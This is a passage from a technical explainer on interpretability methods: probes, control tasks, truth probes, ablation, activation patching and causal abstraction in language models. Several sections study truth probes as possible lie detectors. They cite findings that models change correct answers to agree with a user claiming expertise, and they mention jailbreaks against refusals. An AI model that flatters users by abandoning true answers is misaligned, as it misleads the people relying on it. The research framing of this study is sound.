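where $h$ is the activation and $p$ is the probability that the passage is desperate. Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ to bring $p$ close to the labels, and $w$ then gives the probe's direction. On the toy layer, training might arrive at $w$ = (2.4, 3.2, 0) and $b$ = −4. The debt passage then gets σ(8 − 4) = 0.98 and the garden letter gets σ(0 − 4) = 0.02.

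The researcher then tests the probe on passages left out of training. Many papers report the AUROC instead of the accuracy. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gives 0.

If a probe classifies new passages accurately, the activations carry information about the property, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. For example, if half of all passages are desperate and a probe classifies 90% of all passages correctly, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about whether a passage is desperate, out of a possible 1 bit. Poor accuracy is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might have done better.

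Almost any layer carries information about almost anything in its input. Each layer's activation is a function of the text. If no two passages produce the same activation, the activation identifies the passage and therefore determines everything about it, including whether it has an even number of words. Processing can lose information about the input but can't add any, so no layer has more information about a concept than the text itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

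The same correlation also fits many labels. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cells' activity carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a piece of texture. The correlation gives no reason to choose one of these labels over the others.

A probe's accuracy measures how easily one kind of classifier can learn a property from one set of activations. To interpret that accuracy, researchers need to know what the probe would have scored if the model had done nothing of interest.

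### The majority baseline and the untrained network

The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 90 of 100 test passages are calm, labeling every passage "calm" is 90% accurate. To keep this imbalance from making a probe look better than it is, researchers can use equal numbers of each kind of passage or report the AUROC.

Researchers can also compare a probe with one trained on an untrained network, whose activations still depend on the input words and may carry enough information for the task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 categories. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was right for 96.6% of words, and the same kind of probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors was right for 96.3%. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer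 might seem to have learned nothing about parts of speech.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. They gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be labelled an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

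Suppose two probes sort 100 words into nouns and verbs. Ninety are always one or the other, six can be either, like "love", and four never appeared in the training data. The first probe memorises each word's most common use. It gets the 90 right, plus four of the six ambiguous words and two of the four new ones, so its accuracy is 96%. With random labels, each word always has the same label, even "love", so this probe gets all 96 familiar words right and guesses two of the four new ones correctly. Its control accuracy is 98%, and its selectivity is −2 points. The second probe can detect only whether a word is being used as a noun or a verb. It is also 96% accurate on the real task but only about 50% accurate on random labels, so its selectivity is 46 points. Only the second probe's accuracy is evidence that the network distinguishes nouns from verbs in context.

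Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it memorised so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison with the untrained network. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when the network had been trained.

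This control is open to reasonable objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises its fixed labels, because the part of speech of a real word like "love" changes with context. The best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so it may not be a fair match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.48% on random labels, although the paper's other tests had found it the most selective of those compared. The control treats success on random labels as due to the probe alone, but the activations can contribute too, because they carry information about the words that the labels depend on.

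*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how hard the property is to extract. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the extra bits needed because the probe has to be learned. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words therefore gets a worse score than one that learns a simple rule.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they now tend to design them to rule out a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore created controls by shuffling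 the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so the real probes had detected more than position.

### Why probes are usually linear

Linear probes were the most selective of those Hewitt and Liang tested. They can do little computation, so their success is better evidence that the network has already computed the information. The neural probe, by contrast, often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun. A linear probe also gives researchers a direction that they can delete or add to in later experiments.

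A linear probe's success is often taken to show that the model can use the information too. This assumes that later parts of the network read activations in roughly the way a linear probe does, which is plausible, since each part of a layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. But later layers also include non-linear steps, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. For example, suppose a property is present when the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two cases, so the best linear probe classifies only three of the four points correctly, while a network with a few hidden units can classify all four.

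A failed linear probe may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong property, as happened with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on a board game. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the direction the probe found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require.

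### The first truth probes

Truth is much harder to probe for than part of speech, and more is at stake, because a probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true might serve as a lie detector. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of OPT-6.7b, a Meta model, for 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well.

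Burns and colleagues (2022) took an unsupervised approach, with no labels for which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If a probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training reduces the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The probe's accuracy was often above 80%, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. It was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in the study with the design most current language models use.

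Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30b. Using the last layer, their version of the supervised probe was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 40.8%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The probe must often have given a sentence and its negation the same answer. Training on the original facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%, depending on the layer.

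The CCS probes achieved a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. On the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". The loss formula allows this because a probe that outputs 0.99 for every sentence without a negation and 0.01 for every sentence with one has a loss of 0 + 0.01² = 0.0001, whether or not the sentences are true. Burns and colleagues had foreseen the problem and adjusted the activations to hide which sentence was negated, but the adjustment didn't work on these data.

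Levinstein and Herrmann think better data would help only up to a point. To label statements as true or false, researchers have to choose ones that are settled and unambiguous. Among such statements, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are commonly believed, appear in textbooks and are easy to check online. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and still score well, then fail on controversial questions, where a lie detector would be most useful.

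They also warn against treating the probe's output as the model's own confidence. Someone could forecast share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they wouldn't be what he believes.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for judging whether a model's internal feature represents a belief. A feature can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

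Accuracy means that the decoded answers should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely explain it. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes only for accuracy, and the probes failed to generalize to negated sentences.

Coherence means that the decoded answers should be consistent with each other. Someone who decodes a strong belief that Paris is in France should also decode a strong disbelief that it isn't, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because many properties other than truth obey the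 same logic. "True in the Sherlock Holmes stories" could be coherent. Requiring accuracy too would rule that property out, but the two standards together may still not distinguish being true from being accepted by scientists.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the qualities of a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein want it mainly for practical reasons. A probe is most valuable on questions where nobody knows the answer, and researchers can trust it there only if it has worked on subjects they didn't train it on. A model could still track truth with a different direction for each subject, but it would then have no single representation of truth. Uniformity alone is a very weak test, since a direction for sentence length might work equally well on every subject.

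The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the feature as it would on a belief. Use alone isn't enough, because many things that influence a model's output, such as the previous word's grammar, aren't beliefs.

### Newer evidence on negation

There is now good evidence that the failure on negated sentences occurs only in some models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency came from the weaker models, not the probes. However, their standard for success was low, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5.

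They also ran the untrained-network control on statements about animals, where Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.50–0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with trained weights. This gap is much larger than ELMo's, presumably because nobody can tell from the words alone whether a new statement is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this with a different baseline, a classifier that receives only the wording of each statement and was close to chance on most truth datasets. After training on statements about cities, the classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations, while probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on two Llama-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99.

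When the training statements were about which number is larger and the test statements were about which is smaller, the baseline wording classifier got every answer wrong. The probe on the smaller Llama-2 model scored 0.07, so it had probably learned little more than the wording. The probe on the larger model scored 0.55.

The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

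Poulis and colleagues explain this by separating two directions. One distinguishes true from false in the same way for all sentences, and the other reverses when the sentence contains a negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Bao and colleagues tested this model at about layer 12, which may partly explain why their probes succeeded on only four topics. But this doesn't explain the original failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann trained their probes on layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their result probably has more to do with the older model, their probes or their data.

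### Is there one truth direction or many?

The evidence for uniformity is more mixed. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable much later for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type did well on the others. But the probes barely beat chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

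The result for agreeing with users is hard to interpret because a model that changes its answer after hearing from an expert may be lying or may have been persuaded, in which case a truth probe has no lie to detect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes the poor transfer to differences in prompt format. With identical formats, the directions for falsehood and for agreeing with a mistaken user had cosines of 0.43–0.81 (angles of about 65° to 36°) in the parts of the models that mattered most to both, so the directions are related but not the same.

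When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on every one. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. But such a probe could succeed even if the model had only specific directions. Suppose truth about cities varies along (1, 0) and truth about numbers along (0, 1). A probe along (1, 1) classifies both correctly, even if the model never uses that combination. The transfer between the five kinds of truth is better evidence that they share something. When the researchers steered the model, the specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers, while the general one made it slightly worse.

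Failed transfer doesn't show that the information is missing, either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) collects cases in which a probe fails although a linear probe trained on the right data would work. In one case, a change of writing style reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. One explanation is that the context rotates the truth direction. If truth varies along (1, 0) in one style and (0, 1) in another, a probe trained on the first style is useless on the second, though a probe trained on the second could read it perfectly. The failed transfer is still evidence against uniformity.

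For now, truth probes can be useful without being lie detectors. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions, and 55% of its answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right.

### Chance correlations in larger models

Larger models also give researchers more chances to find meaningless correlations. The clearest demonstration comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their activations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. Its supporters had found that more capable language models had activations more similar to those of vision models.

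Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures of similarity rise with size even for unrelated networks. Many of these measures depend on how strongly the entries of one network's activations vary together with the entries of the other's. For two independent sets of random activations, standardised and with $d_x$ and $d_y$ entries, the expected total of the squared covariances over $n$ inputs is

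$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

which grows as the networks get wider. Deeper networks add to the problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a network of 32 layers and one of 24 provide 768 chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then reset zero to the score that only about 5% of shuffled runs would exceed. If that score is 0.5 and the real one is 0.6, the corrected similarity is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether inputs have the same nearest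 neighbours in both networks. So some of the convergence appears to be real, but it concerns which inputs are close together and not the overall arrangement.

Gröger and colleagues compared networks with each other, not with properties, so Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, speak loosely when they describe this result as showing that larger models have more spurious correlations between activations and properties. But a similar problem affects probes. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries in each activation, which is normally enough for a linear probe to fit any labels on 5,000 training passages, even random ones. Accuracy on the training data is therefore worthless as evidence.

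Searching a large dictionary for a matching feature carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher has ten passages, five of them labeled desperate, and 131,072 features that are each active on a random half of all passages. About 131,072/2¹⁰ = 128 features will match the labels perfectly by chance. With 30 passages, the expected number falls to about 0.0001. Researchers who choose the best layer or feature should therefore test it on passages they didn't use to choose it. They can also shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search to see how good the best match is by chance.

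## Testing whether the model uses the information

A network can carry information that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. A probe on one of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. Most of the information seems to have come from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, probe accuracy was only about 61% when the same kind of network started from random vectors.

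In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted information from BERT's activations to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe on the last layer, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none beat the majority baseline. Then they had BERT identify words from the edited activations. Before the deletion, a probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, against a baseline of 59.3%. Deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at identifying words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, but deleting part-of-speech information reduced it from 94.1% to 12.3%.

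The second result is weaker than it looks because the deletion removed 585 of the activation's 768 dimensions. When Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 random directions instead, accuracy fell to 56.5%, so nearly half of the damage could have come from the number of directions deleted rather than the information in them. The first result has limits too. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last. And when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. A finding that BERT doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

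### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation means deleting part of a network's activity, such as the desperation direction on the toy layer. Researchers run the model with and without that part and compare the outputs. If deleting the direction hurts the model's performance more than deleting a random direction of similar size, the model depends on something along that direction, but the result doesn't show what it is.

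In activation patching, the new value comes from another input. Researchers run the model on a source text and store the activation, then run it on a base text and insert the stored value. To patch a single direction $v$ of length 1, they compute

$$h_{patched} = h_{base} + (p_{source} - p_{base})\,v,$$

where $p$ is the projection onto $v$. The debt passage projects to 2.0 and the garden letter to 0, so patching from the first into the second gives (0.4, −0.3, 3.0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.6, 1.3, 3.0). If the model now continues the garden letter in a desperate tone, a difference between the two texts along this direction is enough to change the tone. That difference might still be a deadline, so the two texts should differ in as little as possible besides the property of interest.

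Steering, which Sofroniew and colleagues used with Claude's emotion directions, doesn't need a source text. It shows that pushing the model along a direction changes its behavior, but not that the model's own variation along that direction normally does, especially if the push is larger than any that occurs naturally. Turning an office's heating up to 40 degrees would make people go home early, but temperature may have nothing to do with when they leave on an ordinary day. Steering can also fail where a probe succeeds. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a common reason why findings don't hold up in use.

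Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence can show. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

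### Swapping Texas for California

Patching is most convincing when we can use the feature's label to predict exactly what the output should become. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a good example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. When asked to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

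To find candidate features, the researchers trained a stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million features that work much like an SAE's. They sorted the features active on this prompt into groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and fixed the groups and labels before any interventions. Then they suppressed one group at a time in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

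Next they ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which California features became active. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California one, Claude answered "Sacramento".

This intervention produced the one wrong answer that the labels predict, whereas random damage could have made Claude give any wrong answer, or none. The result is therefore much better evidence that the Texas group represents the state. The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some of them needed a stronger intervention.

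A group of features represents Texas here, rather than a single "Texas feature". Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Reading features from a stand-in network may also be unreliable in general. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst cases they found for a GPT-2 SAE, an average of only 37% of the features on either list appeared on both. Some of this instability may be GPT-2's own, since such replacements changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Interventions on the real model, like the Texas swap, are therefore the evidence to rely on.

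### Causal abstraction

The Texas experiment compares Claude with a two-step algorithm that finds the state and then its capital. The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of comparison exact. It requires a high-level algorithm with named variables, and a map that matches each variable to a part of the network and translates that part's activity into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if swapping the activity of any of these parts changes the network's output exactly as the corresponding change to the variable changes the algorithm's output.

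*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes if both pairs match, as with two circles followed by two stars, or if both are mismatched. An obvious algorithm has a variable $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and a variable $B_2$ for whether the second does, and answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

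To test a network against the algorithm, researchers take a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. In the algorithm, they give a variable $X$ the value it would have for $s$ and work out the answer to $b$. In the network, they patch the corresponding part $V$ from $s$ into $b$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps on which the two answers agree:

$$IIA = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

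Here $P$ is the set of base and source pairs, $N$ is the network's answer, $A$ is the algorithm's answer, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each of the four objects is either a circle or a star, which gives 16 inputs and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source inputs. One network has a unit for whether the first two objects match, another for whether the last two match, and an output that compares the two units. Swapping the first unit always gives the same output as swapping $B_1$ in the algorithm, so the IIA is 256/256 = 100%.

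A different network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues describe, also has a unit $D_1$ that indicates whether the first pair match. But its unit $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies $D_2$. This network is also right on every input, and a probe could read $B_1$ off $D_1$ perfectly, yet swapping $D_1$ never changes the output. The algorithm predicts a change whenever the base and source differ in $B_1$, which happens in 128 of the 256 pairs. In the other 128, it predicts no change, which matches what the network does. The IIA is therefore 50% even though $D_1$ has no effect, so an IIA, like a probe's accuracy, needs to be compared with a baseline.

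The score also depends on which swaps researchers try. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which swaps to try. Researchers should therefore report the ones they used.

In trained networks, the parts that fit the algorithm are rarely single neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments on a network that had learned this matching task, in which directions fit the algorithm but groups of neurons didn't. The researchers found these directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction or subspace until patching it changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

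*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating such variables on four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. This is a reason for caution about SAE labels, although DAS had the advantage of being trained to find the variable in question.

### Waking a dormant pathway

DAS searches for any direction that produces the right output, and it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens in a network that copies its input. An input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first entry plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The third entry passes the input to the output. The first entry varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, while the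 second would affect the output but is always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, patching the third entry correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Suppose we instead patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the two entries that normally don't affect the output. The projections are about 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two entries. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears completely successful, but it took the difference between the inputs from the first entry and passed it to the output through the second, which was 0 before the patch.

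Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. One prompt says that Mary and John went to the store, and ends just before naming the person John hands a bottle of milk to. The model should complete it with "Mary", and to do this it tracks which name came first. The researchers patched a direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the wrong name more likely. They did this in an MLP block, a group of neurons that earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream, the running total that every block reads from and adds to. They also removed from each direction the part that cannot affect anything later in the model.

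| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference left on average, and anything higher means the preference has shifted to the wrong name. Patching the direction in the MLP block removed nearly half of the preference, although patching the entire block slightly strengthened it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its own.

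Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same test to the copying network's third entry, which everyone agrees is the good direction. Removing its disconnected part turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction fails the test. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, patching gives 5, but so does patching along the corresponding part of the bad direction. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the activation space swaps the two directions' roles.

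The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues think DAS found nothing in the MLP block, because only 4% of answers switched. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part matters if patching it removes half of the model's preference for the right name, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. That is true in general, but their measure can exaggerate. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, that is a reduction of about 50% by their measure, even though the probability has hardly changed.

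The two groups mostly agree on the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream, so neither group believes that GPT-2 keeps the order of the names in the MLP block. The most useful check from the dispute is to patch the whole component as well as the direction inside it. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the component may contain two signals that normally cancel out, or the patch may have created a signal that wasn't there. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, because such directions seem to exist in nearly every MLP block that lies between two communicating parts of a model.

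### Self-repair and the choice of ablation

Ablation can also miss parts that the model uses. When researchers delete an attention head, a part that moves information between tokens, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 extra points when the first is missing. Ablation then shows a loss of only 1 point. Hu and colleagues report that the amount of self-repair varies from input to input, so researchers can't correct the error by adding a constant.

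Deleting part of a network can also make that part seem necessary when it isn't. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, while birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits that normally receive input from the region. Deleting part of a network may similarly break later parts that could have worked without it if they had been given a chance to adjust.

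Researchers also have to choose a replacement for the deleted value, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, calm passages might project to 5.0 along a direction and desperate ones to 5.2. Setting the projection to 0 gives the later layers a value that no real passage produces, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to desperation. Setting it to the average, 5.1, changes each activation by only 0.1 and may do no harm. Patching in the value from a passage of the other kind changes it by 0.2, the full difference between calm and desperate passages.

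Mueller and colleagues therefore build their benchmark on patching from real inputs. What patching tests still depends on the source input. If the source sentence has "Mary" and "John" in the opposite order, patching tests how the model uses word order. If it has an unrelated name in place of "Mary", patching tests how the model distinguishes the right name from a random one. A part of the model might matter for the second task but not the first. A result that holds under several ablation methods and several kinds of source is much more convincing than a large effect under one method and one kind of source.

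### If the map can be anything

A cleverly chosen map can make a network pass the test for an algorithm it doesn't seem to follow. The network whose unit $D_2$ computes the answer directly has no unit for whether the second pair match, and nothing reads its unit $D_1$. But suppose the map sets $B_1$ equal to $D_1$ and defines $B_2$ as true when $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same value. To change $B_1$ while keeping $B_2$ fixed, we flip both units, and the output flips, as it should under the algorithm. To change $B_2$ alone, we flip only $D_2$, and the output flips again. All 256 swaps give the correct output for both variables, so the IIA rises to 100%.

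Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a far more general result, which Geiger and colleagues summarise. For any algorithm that solves a task, some map makes a network match it, provided the network also solves the task, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and has layers that lose almost no information. A perfect score would therefore be no evidence of which algorithm the network follows.

Allowing only linear maps, such as those that assign variables to directions, rules out the trick above, because no straight line separates the cases where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal from those where they differ. But this restriction assumes that networks represent things linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out, so it may miss real representations. Without the restriction, researchers can find any representation they like. This problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma.

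The harm from testing only linear maps depends partly on how often models represent variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model has been shown to represent this way. But they cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's length. So linear maps are a reasonable first choice for language models, though failing to find a variable with them doesn't prove that it is absent.

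Another possible reply is that the parts a map picks out must be natural in some sense, or that we need a theory of what a part represents that doesn't depend only on its causal role. Geiger and colleagues resist adding such a condition to the definition. Researchers can use even a strange map to control the network, because it specifies exactly what to change to get each result the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues therefore accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a complicated map, but deny that every such implementation explains the network's behavior.

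Geiger and colleagues want an explanation to predict behavior on new inputs. If a child solves the matching task by judging each pair and comparing the results, we would expect the child to manage the same task with arrows in place of shapes. A network that had memorised all 16 combinations of circles and stars would fail with arrows, however well some map fitted it on the original shapes. They report that Huang and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models. The variables Huang and colleagues located with linear maps helped predict how the models would do on variations of a task, such as checking whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes.

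This reply seems right for judging a particular claim, although it gives "implements" a much weaker meaning than most readers expect. The interesting question is then whether a map found on some inputs still works on others, rather than whether any map exists, and researchers can test this. The more freedom a map has, the more demanding the new inputs should be. Searching for a map in the same way on an untrained network also helps. A high score there would show that the score comes from the map's flexibility rather than from anything the network has learned, as when a probe memorises random labels.

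### What matters and what it does

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the model's behavior, and its role is the operation it performs. Researchers often claim to have found a part's role when they have only shown that it is relevant.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this step on attention heads in three language models with 7–8 billion parameters. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had to add and subtract clock times. Deleting five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, leaving it with about 15% of its original probability. For other kinds of question, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads. Restoring the most important head's normal activation over the prompt repaired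 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from these results that the head represents which operation to perform.

Quirke then patched the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the activation carried "add", the patch should make the answer that addition would give more likely. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target. The patch had carried over something general about the prompt, and without the control the rise would have looked like evidence for "add".

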